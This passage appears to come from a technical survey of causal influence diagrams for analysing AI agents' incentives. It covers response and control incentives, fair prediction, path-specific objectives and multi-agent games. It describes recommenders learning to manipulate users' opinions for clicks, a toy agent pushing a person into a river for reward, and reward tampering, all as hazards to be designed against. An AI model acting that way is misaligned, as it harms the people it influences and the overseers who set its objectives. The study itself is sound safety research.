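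A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the pruned graph still has a directed path from X to the decision. The test is sound because some optimal policy uses only the arrows that survive pruning, and X cannot affect that policy's decisions if no path is left. To prove the test complete, Everitt and colleagues adapt the cipher. They set X to 1 by default and multiply the sign that reaches W by X. An intervention that sets X to 0 makes this product 0, so the agent's decision can no longer match S₁ better than chance. Without the intervention, an optimal policy matches S₁ every time, so the intervention must change its decision in at least some cases.

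A response incentive is desirable for some variables and undesirable for others. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but a response incentive on race or gender means that every optimal policy is unfair by one common definition.

### Value of control

X has positive value of control if the agent could score higher by choosing the rule that generates X as well as its own policy:

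max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g].

Here π is the policy and g is a new function for X, which may use only X's existing parents and random input. The recommender gains nothing from choosing g for the later opinion, because the best it could do is make every opinion strong, and its provocative post already does that.

The test, as in 2019, is whether the pruned graph has a directed path from X to a utility node. In the tracker example, controlling the stride-length setting has no value, because its only path to fitness includes an arrow that pruning deletes. Ross Shachter pointed out in 1986 that X must have a directed path to the utility, but without pruning, cases like this one also pass that test.

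The soundness proof starts by giving the agent its best replacement function for X. In this altered model, some optimal policy uses only the remaining arrows. X has no effect on the utility under that policy, so the agent would have got the same utility with the original function.

The proof of completeness has two cases. If the path avoids the decision, every variable along it can copy the one before, with X normally 0, so setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof uses the cipher with X normally 0, so the signal never arrives. Setting X to 1 restores the signal and raises the best expected utility from 0 to 1. In this second case, the agent wants control over X only to become better informed.

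### Instrumental control incentives

The last concept concerns variables that an agent can affect and that in turn affect its utility. Suppose the agent observes o and follows an optimal policy. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken under an alternative decision d. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed the agent's real decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

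E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In a post for the working group's series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy makes a difference to the utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

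When the recommender shows a moderate user the provocative post, the user's opinion becomes strong and the chance of a click is 0.7. If the user saw that post but kept the moderate opinion they would have had after the calm post, the chance would fall to 0.4. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the later opinion. It has no such incentive for users whose opinions were already strong, because neither post would change their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggested removing the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

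The test is whether the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The graph doesn't need pruning, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect the utility, so replacing X by X_d leaves the utility unchanged. If there is a path, suppose the decision can be 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. Holding X at the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

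### The same graph with other numbers

All four incentives are possible on the recommender's graph, but only the instrumental control incentive is present for the variables considered so far. This reverses if neither post affects anybody's opinion and the click chances stay the same. A calm post is then better for moderate users (0.5 against 0.4), and a provocative post is better for the others (0.7 against 0.5). Matching posts to users earns 0.6 on average. Without the model, the system does best by showing everyone the provocative post, which earns 0.55.

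| | Allowed by the graph | Provocative post makes opinions strong | Neither post changes opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information of the model | Yes | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Response incentive on the original opinion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value of control of the later opinion | Yes | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the later opinion | Yes | Yes, with moderate users | No |

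A graphical criterion shows whether an incentive exists for some choice of numbers. If the criterion rules an incentive out, no choice of numbers can create it, so the criteria are most useful for showing that a design is free of a particular incentive. *MONA* (2025), for example, uses the criterion for instrumental control in such a proof. If the criterion does not rule an incentive out, the analyst still has to check the numbers to see whether it exists.

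With the first set of numbers, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, even though opinions have no value of control. Value of control measures what the agent would gain from more control than it already has, and the recommender can already make every opinion strong. Everitt and colleagues describe instrumental control incentives as a refinement of value of control. This is right for graphs, where any variable that can have an instrumental control incentive can also have value of control, but with particular numbers a variable can have only the incentive.

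An instrumental control incentive also doesn't always mean that the agent acts for the sake of its effect on the variable. Suppose a calm post had only a 0.3 chance of a click. The system would prefer the provocative post, with its 0.4 chance, even if opinions never moved. The incentive on the later opinion would remain, since the system would still earn more when the opinion changed. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask instead whether the agent would choose differently if its decision had no effect on the variable. For a moderate user, the answer is yes when the calm post's chance is 0.5 and no when it is 0.3.

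Because the definition uses ≠, it also covers effects that lower the agent's utility. If a heating controller's utility includes the electricity bill, the controller has an instrumental control incentive on the bill even when the best decision is to heat the room and pay more. Side effects that make no difference to the utility do not count. Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), added a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence serves its goal.

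### What the tests require of the diagram

All these concepts except the value of information require every arrow to be causal. Everitt and colleagues show this with pairs of diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives. In the recommender example, if every user started out moderate, the post alone would determine the later opinion. An analyst could then drop the arrow from the later opinion to the click, make the click depend only on the post, and still get every probability right. The instrumental control incentive on opinion would vanish from the diagram, even though the provocative post would still get clicks by changing people's opinions. Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition.

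The tests also give only yes or no answers, so they cannot show that one incentive is stronger than another. This matters when a system has a weak incentive to manipulate its users and a strong one to help them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### Several decisions

Most agents make more than one decision. The working group's series describes two ways of applying the single-decision tests to them. An analyst can treat every decision except one as following fixed rules, but an agent that gained new information or powers would probably adjust its other decisions too. The analyst can instead treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but the results then no longer show which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to.

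van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, dealt with several decisions directly, for value of information only. Their result covers diagrams that are "soluble". In a soluble diagram, the decisions have an order in which the agent can work out the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. To check this, an analyst gives every decision an extra parent that stands for its rule. The decision and its observations must then d-separate the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities downstream of it. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition, and so do some agents that forget.

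The criterion again works by pruning, but the analyst has to delete arrows one at a time and repeat the test, because one deletion can make another arrow useless. Suppose an agent reads a gauge in the morning and leaves itself a note, and in the evening sees both the note and the morning's reading. The note adds nothing to the reading, so the analyst deletes the arrow from the note to the evening decision. The morning decision then has no path to the utility, so the arrow from the gauge to the morning decision is useless too. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that an observation has no value if its arrow is deleted. van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for chance variables, that an observation whose arrow remains has value for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

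The single-decision proof does not extend to multiple decisions, because a later decision can make information at an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, sees the same coin flip X before each, and scores a point if its second decision matches X. It can copy X at the second decision, so seeing X at the first has no value. To avoid this, van Merwijk and colleagues give the second decision a task of its own, which amounts to the following game.

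1. Two more coins lie hidden in boxes numbered 0 and 1, and X is also 0 or 1.
2. At the first decision, the agent picks a box.
3. At the second decision, it sees X and the coin in the box it picked. It then names a box and says which way up that box's coin is.
4. It scores one point for describing the coin correctly and another for naming the box whose number is X.

If the agent sees X at the first decision, it opens box X and scores 2 points every time. If it doesn't, it opens the right box half the time. When it opens the wrong box, its best option is to name box X and guess, which averages 1.5 points. It therefore averages 1.75 points overall, so seeing X at the first decision raises its average score by 0.25 points.

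With more than one decision, the proof nests such tasks in a tree, so that each later decision must pass on what an earlier one chose. Tasks that share variables could interfere with one another, so the proof first copies the shared variables into a larger graph and shows that any value of information there also exists in the original graph. It then solves the decisions from last to first. The final decision must copy its observation, and given that, so must the one before it.

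The criterion does not determine whether an agent benefits from remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent scores a point if its second choice matches its first. The arrow from the first choice to the second remains after pruning, but the agent can pick both choices in advance, so it doesn't need to remember the first.

van Merwijk and colleagues applied the criterion to robots that receive a suggested action from a person before each of their own. All the arrows from suggestions to actions survive, so the suggestions can be worth observing. The same holds for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and it supports earlier claims that such robots have reason to learn from people. Comparable criteria for control and response incentives over several decisions were left for later work.

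### When the diagram is not soluble

Memory matters more when a past decision contains information the agent can't otherwise see. Suppose the agent sees a coin at its first decision, but at its second sees only its first choice. It scores a point if its second choice matches the coin. It can score every time by matching the coin at the first decision and repeating that choice at the second. If it could not see its first choice, it would score half the time.

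This diagram is not soluble, because at the second decision the agent has to know whether its rule for the first was to copy the coin or to reverse it. Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion in 2020 that can show that some observations in such diagrams are worthless, but nobody knows whether it is complete. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves part of what completeness would require. The result applies to graphs in which every decision can affect the utility and every observation has an open path to it. If one of the separation conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion also fails for every observation, then every observation has value for some choice of numbers.

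The main obstacle was that an earlier decision can pass information to a later one. If the observations available at the earlier decision determine the right answer, that decision can pass the answer on, and the later decision no longer needs its own observation. Carey and colleagues therefore limit what the earlier decision can pass on. In the box example, the number of one box and the coin inside it are both observed at the earlier decision, but it can pass on only one bit. The later decision has to name a box and describe its coin. The best use of the bit is to report the coin, so the later decision still needs to observe the box's number. The remaining conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion may or may not be necessary, and Carey and colleagues give examples in which their own construction fails.

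*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures the largest gain that a given improvement in information could bring to a single decision-maker. Computing this for perfect information is NP-complete even if the decision-maker forgets nothing, so no fast general method is known. Computing the value of a better memory belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder.

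## Unfair predictions and manipulated users, 2022

Two papers at the 2022 AAAI conference applied the single-decision tests to types of systems companies already used. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) asked when training encourages a program to treat groups of people more unequally than its training data does. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to train agents, such as content recommenders, so that they gain nothing by manipulating people.

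### Predictions that are less fair than the data

In an influence diagram, a program that makes predictions about people is an agent with one decision, its prediction. Its observations are the features it receives, such as an applicant's degree. Its utility is higher the closer the prediction comes to the label, which is the outcome recorded in the data. Ashurst and colleagues say that the program introduces unfairness between two groups, such as men and women, if

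|gap in average prediction| − |gap in average label|

is positive. They call this quantity the introduced total variation.

Suppose 80% of male applicants for a job have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics, while for women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass the employer's test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A program that predicts "pass" or "fail" from the degree makes the fewest errors by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts success for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.6. If the program instead predicted a probability and were trained to minimise squared error, its best predictions would be 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap would stay at 0.012.

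Predicting probabilities does not always prevent a gap between groups. In another example, a program predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. Students with high aptitude pass the final test 95% of the time and the others 5% of the time, so the labels show no gap between men and women. But the initial test is biased, because all the men with high aptitude pass it and only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. Students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time, whatever their gender. To make the fewest errors, the program predicts that whoever passed the initial test will pass the final one. This is right about 90% of the time, but it introduces a gap of 0.05. If the program predicts probabilities instead, the gap is still 0.04.

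The gap disappears if the program also knows each student's gender, because it can then correct for the bias in the initial test. A woman who failed that test now gets a probability of 0.14 instead of about 0.10, and a man who failed it gets 0.05. The averages for men and women are both exactly 0.5. But a woman who passed gets 0.903 instead of 0.905, and she might reasonably object to getting even a slightly lower probability because of her gender.

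Ashurst and colleagues proved a graphical condition for each case. Training can encourage an introduced gap only if some feature is worth observing, by the usual d-separation test, and is also d-connected to gender. This criterion is sound and complete if the designers may choose any loss function, meaning any way of penalising errors. Under squared error, and other loss functions for which the best prediction is the expected label, encouraging a gap also requires that gender is not a feature and that the graph allows gender to have value of information. In the hiring example, the degree blocks every path from gender to the test result, so gender would add no useful information. In the music example, the initial test is a collider between gender and aptitude, so observing it opens a path from gender to the final result.

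The proof that these conditions are necessary takes one line. For a group a,

E(prediction | a) = E(E(label | features) | a) = E(E(label | features, a) | a) = E(label | a).

The middle step holds if group membership is already a feature, or if it adds nothing to the other features. Ashurst and colleagues did not prove the converse for these loss functions, but they sampled 1,000 random six-node models that met each set of conditions. The introduced gap exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models when the loss function counted errors, and in 16% when it was of the better-behaved kind.

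Supplying gender to the program contradicts the common advice to withhold it, and differs from one remedy in *Agent Incentives*. In that paper, Everitt and colleagues considered a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school, which their race has influenced. Every optimal predictor may then be counterfactually unfair, meaning that an applicant would have got a different prediction if their race had been different. They suggested withholding the high school from the predictor. The two remedies serve different definitions of fairness. Equal group averages do not guarantee that an individual's prediction would stay the same if their gender changed. Withholding the initial music test, however, would leave the program with nothing on which to base its predictions. The benefit of using probabilities is also easy to lose. In the hiring example, an employer who accepts everyone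 with a score above 0.5 brings back the gap of 0.6.

Unfairness can also arise through a causal path that looks harmless. Suppose reviewers value degrees in maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A program learns to predict their scores from the degree alone. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it will give maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. An auditor who regards the degree as a legitimate criterion might approve the program, even though it uses the degree as a proxy for gender.

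Pearl's concept of a path-specific effect can reveal the problem. To find the effect of gender through the degree, one changes an applicant's gender but passes the change only along the path through the degree. Along every other path, the variables keep the values they would have had without the change. This effect is 0 on the reviewers' scores and 0.72 on the program's. Comparing the overall gap between men and women would not have revealed this, since the gap falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the program's.

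### An objective that ignores some effects

Farquhar and colleagues used path-specific effects to decide which consequences of an agent's action should count towards its reward. Their method is meant for "delicate" states, which are hard to specify a reward for and which an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing. People's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them from best to worst. A reward function that the agent can alter is another, because the altered function might no longer apply a penalty that the designers had added for altering it.

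The recommender from the previous section shows how the method works. A provocative post makes a moderate user's opinion strong, which raises the chance of a click. Suppose the designers now score each post by the chance that the user would click if their opinion had not changed.

| | Calm post | Provocative post, real chance of a click | Provocative post, scored against the original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
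| User with a moderate opinion | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| User with a strong opinion | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

These scores equal the click chances in the earlier case where neither post changes opinions, so the best policy is again to show calm posts to moderate users and provocative posts to the others. Observing the opinion is again worth 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. The original opinion now has a response incentive, which it lacked under the old objective. The later opinion no longer has an instrumental control incentive, because it no longer affects the score. The real click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

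In general, let U(a, z) be the utility if the agent takes action a and the delicate state has the value z. Let Z(a) be the delicate state that would follow action a. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective compares each action with a default action ā, and counts only the effects that bypass the delicate state:

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)).

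1. The designers draw the causal graph and mark the delicate part of the state.
2. They choose a default action, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
3. They estimate how the delicate state would develop after the default action. Ideally they simulate a policy they trust. Otherwise they can write a rule for how the state tends to change, or hold it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.
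4. They simulate the agent's possible actions, substitute this estimate for the delicate state wherever it would affect the reward or the rest of the environment, and train the agent on the resulting reward.

The substitution removes every directed path from the action to the delicate state, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive for that state. Two of the earlier designs against reward tampering are special cases in which the reward function is the delicate state. The agent that scores plans by its current reward function holds that state fixed, and the counterfactual agent uses a trusted policy.

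Step 4 requires a simulator or strong assumptions. When an action has effects over several steps, the objective combines what would happen to the same user after two different actions, and no experiment can measure both outcomes.

### Two simulations

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a toy world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans with the person's position held fixed, so it expects no benefit from pushing them and takes the long route.

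If the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short way. This happened when Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Subtracting a penalty of 11 for each barge, a penalty not used in training, brought the average to 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The agent has no incentive under this objective to change whether the person is in the river, so it would not try to help them out.

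The other experiment used a simulated recommendation service that David Krueger and colleagues had designed in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks recommended articles and learned to predict clicks. Clicking made users more likely to return, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for this selection, so that it no longer rewarded recommenders for changing users' preferences.

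They ran each version 100 times, for 2,000 steps. All three ways of estimating the delicate state slowed the drift in users' preferences, and simulating a baseline policy worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger's own remedy, which moved the recommenders to different users at every step, reduced the drift at first but later increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate and users saw more of what they already liked.

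But preferences also drifted when the recommendations were random. The simulation's rules made users like whatever they saw, so every recommender changed their preferences. The experiment is good evidence that selection had been rewarding manipulation and that the new objective reduced this. But it is little help in estimating the size of the effect on real people, whose preferences do not follow the designers' rules.

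### Influence without an incentive

Removing an incentive protects a delicate state only if the state is also "stable", meaning that an agent's side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions, but have no general way to prove stability.

A path-specific objective can remove the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions without preventing the changes. Suppose a moderate user whose opinion stayed the same would click on the provocative post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The provocative post then scores higher than the calm one even when the system ignores its effect on opinions. The system shows it to everybody, and every moderate user ends up with a strong opinion.

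Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised a related objection to the redesigned recommender in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designers make the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the data, players who have learned to use the mace always overrate it too, so the system cannot determine which one caused the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to skill, it will keep promoting the mace exactly as before.

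Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can act as its proxy. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers behind the redesign agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect. They changed the name "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. His point seems right to me as a matter of prediction: the

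 data give the system no reason to prefer the explanation its designers had in mind.

The designers could also treat the player's skill as delicate. Koen Holtman pointed out in a comment on the post that each channel they treat as delicate leaves the system less able to sell anything. Deciding which channels to block is therefore a moral and commercial choice as well as a technical one, and designers cannot make it from the graph alone.

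Holtman also gave an example in which the redesign helps. A site suggests five posts one at a time, and a user leaves after failing to click on one. A user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on each cat post. The chance for a first panda post is only 0.4, but users who click on it become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts average 2 clicks and five cat posts slightly less than 1, so an ordinary recommender chooses pandas. A recommender that ignores the change in taste chooses cats. But to build it, the designers need to know what users would have clicked on before the site influenced them. Training on a single post per user would provide this information but discard most of the data.

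### Penalising changes in preferences

Designers can instead penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) estimated, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences. They defined a set of "safe shifts" and penalised departures from them. In their simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. The method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they can only check whether the model predicts behaviour.

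In the recommender example, a penalty of more than 0.2 clicks for each changed opinion would make calm posts the better choice for moderate users. The penalty would still work in the version where the path-specific objective fails, because it counts side effects too. But the designers have to decide which changes are bad and how bad they are, which is the problem Farquhar and colleagues were trying to avoid.

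A penalty also gives the agent a new reason to control people. Carey observes in his thesis that the delicate state now affects the agent's utility, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive to keep it near the baseline. That might be welcome if outside groups were using the site to radicalise its users, but less so if the recommender steered users back from new interests they had discovered for themselves. Unlike the penalty, a path-specific objective leaves users free to change.

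Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, were more pessimistic about removing the incentive. They used causal influence diagrams to describe how a recommender could raise its reward by changing its users, and showed that Q-learning learned to do this in a simple simulation of media recommendation. They argued that remedies for similar tampering do not work for user tampering. One difference is that designers can store a copy of a reward function and consult it later, but can only estimate what a user would have wanted. Carroll and colleagues offer a partial answer with a method that learns from users' behaviour over time how their preferences change, and that could in principle use real data.

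## Extending the diagrams to games between several agents, 2021 to 2025

In a diagram with one agent, everyone else is part of the environment and follows fixed rules. Suppose an employer's automated hiring system favours applicants with degrees, and an analyst studying an applicant's choices draws that system as a chance node. If the government sent everyone to university, the employer could no longer learn anything from a degree and would have reason to change the hiring rule, but the analyst's diagram would still contain the old rule. The same problem arises whenever a designer, a user and a system adapt to one another.

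From 2021, a group based mainly at Oxford extended causal incentive analysis to games between several agents. The group started from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes.

### Equilibria in a diagram

Once every agent has a policy, a MAID gives the probability of every outcome and each agent's expected utility. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent higher expected utility while the other agents keep theirs. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

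Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. The employer sees only whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 from getting the job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The employer gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The game has three kinds of equilibrium.

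- Nobody goes to university, and the employer hires people without degrees. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- Everyone goes to university. The employer hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time. The worker expects 3.5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones go half the time. The employer hires every graduate and 80% of the others. The worker expects 4.

An analyst who knows the payoffs still cannot say which of these will happen. Some games have equilibria that are easier to dismiss.

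### Discarding empty threats

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) brought two standard ways of discarding equilibria into MAIDs. An example from the group's later work, a warehouse with two robots, illustrates both. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two sees robot one's choice, then decides whether to patrol. Moving quickly sometimes breaks things, which a patrol can repair, but patrolling uses energy and can obstruct robot one. The expected payoffs are as follows, with robot one's first.

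| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

If neither robot randomises, there are three equilibria.

1. Robot one moves quickly, and robot two would patrol whatever robot one did.
2. Robot one moves quickly, and robot two patrols only after a quick move.
3. Robot one moves slowly, and robot two patrols only after a quick move.

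The first equilibrium depends on robot two's empty threat to patrol if robot one moves slowly. After a slow move, robot two would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best responses in every subgame, which is a part of the game that the agents can solve without the rest. Robot two's choice after a slow move is a subgame, so the first equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

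Robot one gets 2 in both of the remaining equilibria. But if robot two occasionally makes a mistake, robot one should move quickly, because a mistake raises its payoff from 2 to 4 after a quick move and lowers it from 2 to 1 after a slow one. Only the second equilibrium is therefore "trembling hand perfect", meaning that it still holds when players occasionally make mistakes.

In a game tree, a subgame is a branch with everything that follows it, provided that no player inside the branch could mistake it for another. In a MAID, an analyst can find subgames from the arrows. A set of nodes forms a subgame if it meets two conditions:

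- it contains every node whose decision rule or probabilities could matter to a decision in the set, according to an extended version of Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance;
- it contains every node on a directed path between two of its members.

This method can find subgames that do not appear in the game tree. Suppose the employer in the hiring game cares only about the worker's degree, not how hard the worker works. The tree still has no smaller subgame, because the employer cannot tell a lazy graduate from a hard-working one. In the diagram, the worker's temperament is irrelevant to the employer's decision, so the hiring decision forms a subgame. Subgame perfection can therefore exclude more empty threats in a MAID than in the equivalent tree. This does not help with the original hiring game, because each side's best rule depends on the other's.

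Subgames also save computation. The algorithm in the 2021 paper solves the smallest subgames first, fixes the answers and works outwards. Where several decisions depend on one another in a circle, it converts that part of the diagram into a tree and passes it to Gambit, an existing program for solving games. The algorithm is never slower than solving the whole game as a tree, and is often exponentially faster.

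The group implemented the algorithm in PyCID, a free Python library. PyCID draws single-agent and multi-agent diagrams, works out which decisions depend on which, finds subgame perfect equilibria and converts diagrams into trees. The group's website, Causal Incentives, lists a 2021 paper on the library from SciPy, a conference on scientific computing in Python.

### Interventions that the players may not know about

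A MAID can be used to predict what agents will do, but its arrows may not be causal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore introduced the causal game, a MAID whose arrows are causal whatever policies the agents choose. Adding functions and random inputs turns a causal game into a structural causal game, which also supports counterfactuals.

Hammond and colleagues pair each causal game with a mechanised graph, which gives every variable an extra parent representing the rule that generates it. A decision's extra parent is the agent's decision rule, and arrows into it show what the agent takes into account when choosing that rule. In the hiring game, arrows run both ways between the worker's rule and the employer's, so the mechanised graph has a cycle, although the original diagram has none.

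The extra nodes let the analyst distinguish two kinds of intervention. If the agents learn of an intervention before they choose their policies, the analyst changes a rule node and lets the other agents respond. If they learn of it too late or not at all, the analyst changes the ordinary variable and leaves every policy unchanged.

Suppose the worker has to go to university. An employer who knows this will expect half the graduates to be hard-working. The employer gains (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 on average by hiring a graduate and loses 0.5 on average by rejecting one, so the employer hires. The worker gains 5 from the job and loses 1.5 on average by going to university, which leaves 3.5.

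An employer who does not know about the change keeps the old hiring rule. In the equilibrium where nobody went to university, that rule could treat graduates in any way because there were none. If the employer hires graduates with probability q, the worker's expected payoff is now 5q − 1.5, which can be as low as −1.5. In the other two equilibria, the employer already hired every graduate, so the worker's expected payoff is still 3.5. A causal question about a game can therefore have several answers, and an analyst has to ask whether a result holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

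Real agents may know about some interventions and not others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between known and unknown interventions to games where each agent may know about a different set, and proves that any causal intervention can be built from four basic types.

Counterfactuals need further assumptions, because the probabilities in an agent's policy do not determine what it would have done in another situation. Hammond and colleagues assume that the agent randomises independently in each situation and under each rule. It can also be unclear which equilibrium the players would have reached if the rules had been different. By default, Hammond and colleagues recompute every player's policy, although this can discard evidence about how the players actually behaved.

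The paper's main case study is the British home insurance market, where firms attract new customers with low prices and charge more at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, had proposed banning this price difference. In the model, two firms have 60% and 40% of the customers, and a policy costs £206 to supply. Switching firms costs 72% of customers £38, and the others never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244. Hammond and colleagues calculate that after the ban, the larger firm charges everyone £288 and the smaller firm charges £250. The average customer ends up about £29 worse off, whereas the regulator expected customers to gain.

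However, the new prices are not an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, the larger firm's mobile customers are indifferent between staying and switching. Whichever firm they choose, the other could win them all by charging £1 less. If they split, at least one of the firms would still gain from the cut. The case study is a useful example of how to state a regulator's prediction precisely, but its figures are not good evidence about the ban.

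Hammond and colleagues suggested extending the four incentive concepts to several agents in causal games by asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any equilibrium, but they left the general theory to later work. Other researchers soon used causal games to define deception.

### Agents with poor memories

A Nash equilibrium may not exist if agents forget things and randomise separately at each decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studied two kinds of bad memory. A forgetful agent does not remember what it saw or chose earlier, while an absent-minded agent does not remember whether it has already made a decision. In the mechanised graph, the absent-minded agent has one rule node with arrows to two or more decisions, because it must use the same rule each time. The paper won the best paper award at TARK, a conference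 on rationality and knowledge.

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match and Bob wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses if his two answers disagree. He forgets his first answer before giving the second. If he randomises separately each time, he may contradict himself, but if he always gives the same answer, Alice can exploit it. The game therefore has no equilibrium in "behavioural" policies, which randomise independently at each decision. It does have one in mixed policies, where Bob tosses a coin before the game to choose a complete plan for both answers. Every multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but describing a mixed policy can take exponentially more numbers than describing a behavioural one.

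Mixed policies can make an absent-minded agent worse off. In a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether the current one is the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4 and driving on pays 1. If the driver leaves with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 1/3. A driver who chooses a plan in advance can only plan to leave at every exit or at none, so no mixed policy averages more than 1. A reinforcement learning agent is absent-minded in the same sense if it applies one fixed policy at every time step, using only the current state.

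A game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies if no agent's own decision rules depend on one another in a cycle, even if the agents lack perfect recall. The same condition made single-agent diagrams soluble, and a computer can check it quickly from the graph.

Fox and colleagues also considered agents who take advice from a trusted mediator. In their example, Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends Bob a signal that does not reduce her payoff. Bob gets 6 if he does not hire her. If he hires her, he gets 10 if she is hard-working and 0 if she is lazy, while Alice gets 4 if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. Bob learns nothing from the signal, since a lazy Alice would send the same one as a hard-working Alice. He never hires her, even if a mediator privately recommends a complete plan to each of them before the game.

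The result changes if the mediator waits until Alice knows her type. The mediator then picks one of two signals at random and reveals it only to a hard-working Alice. A lazy Alice has to guess the signal and is right half the time. When Bob sees the right signal, Alice is twice as likely to be hard-working as lazy, so he hires her. Alice's average payoff rises from 0 to 3.5 and Bob's from 6 to 6.5.

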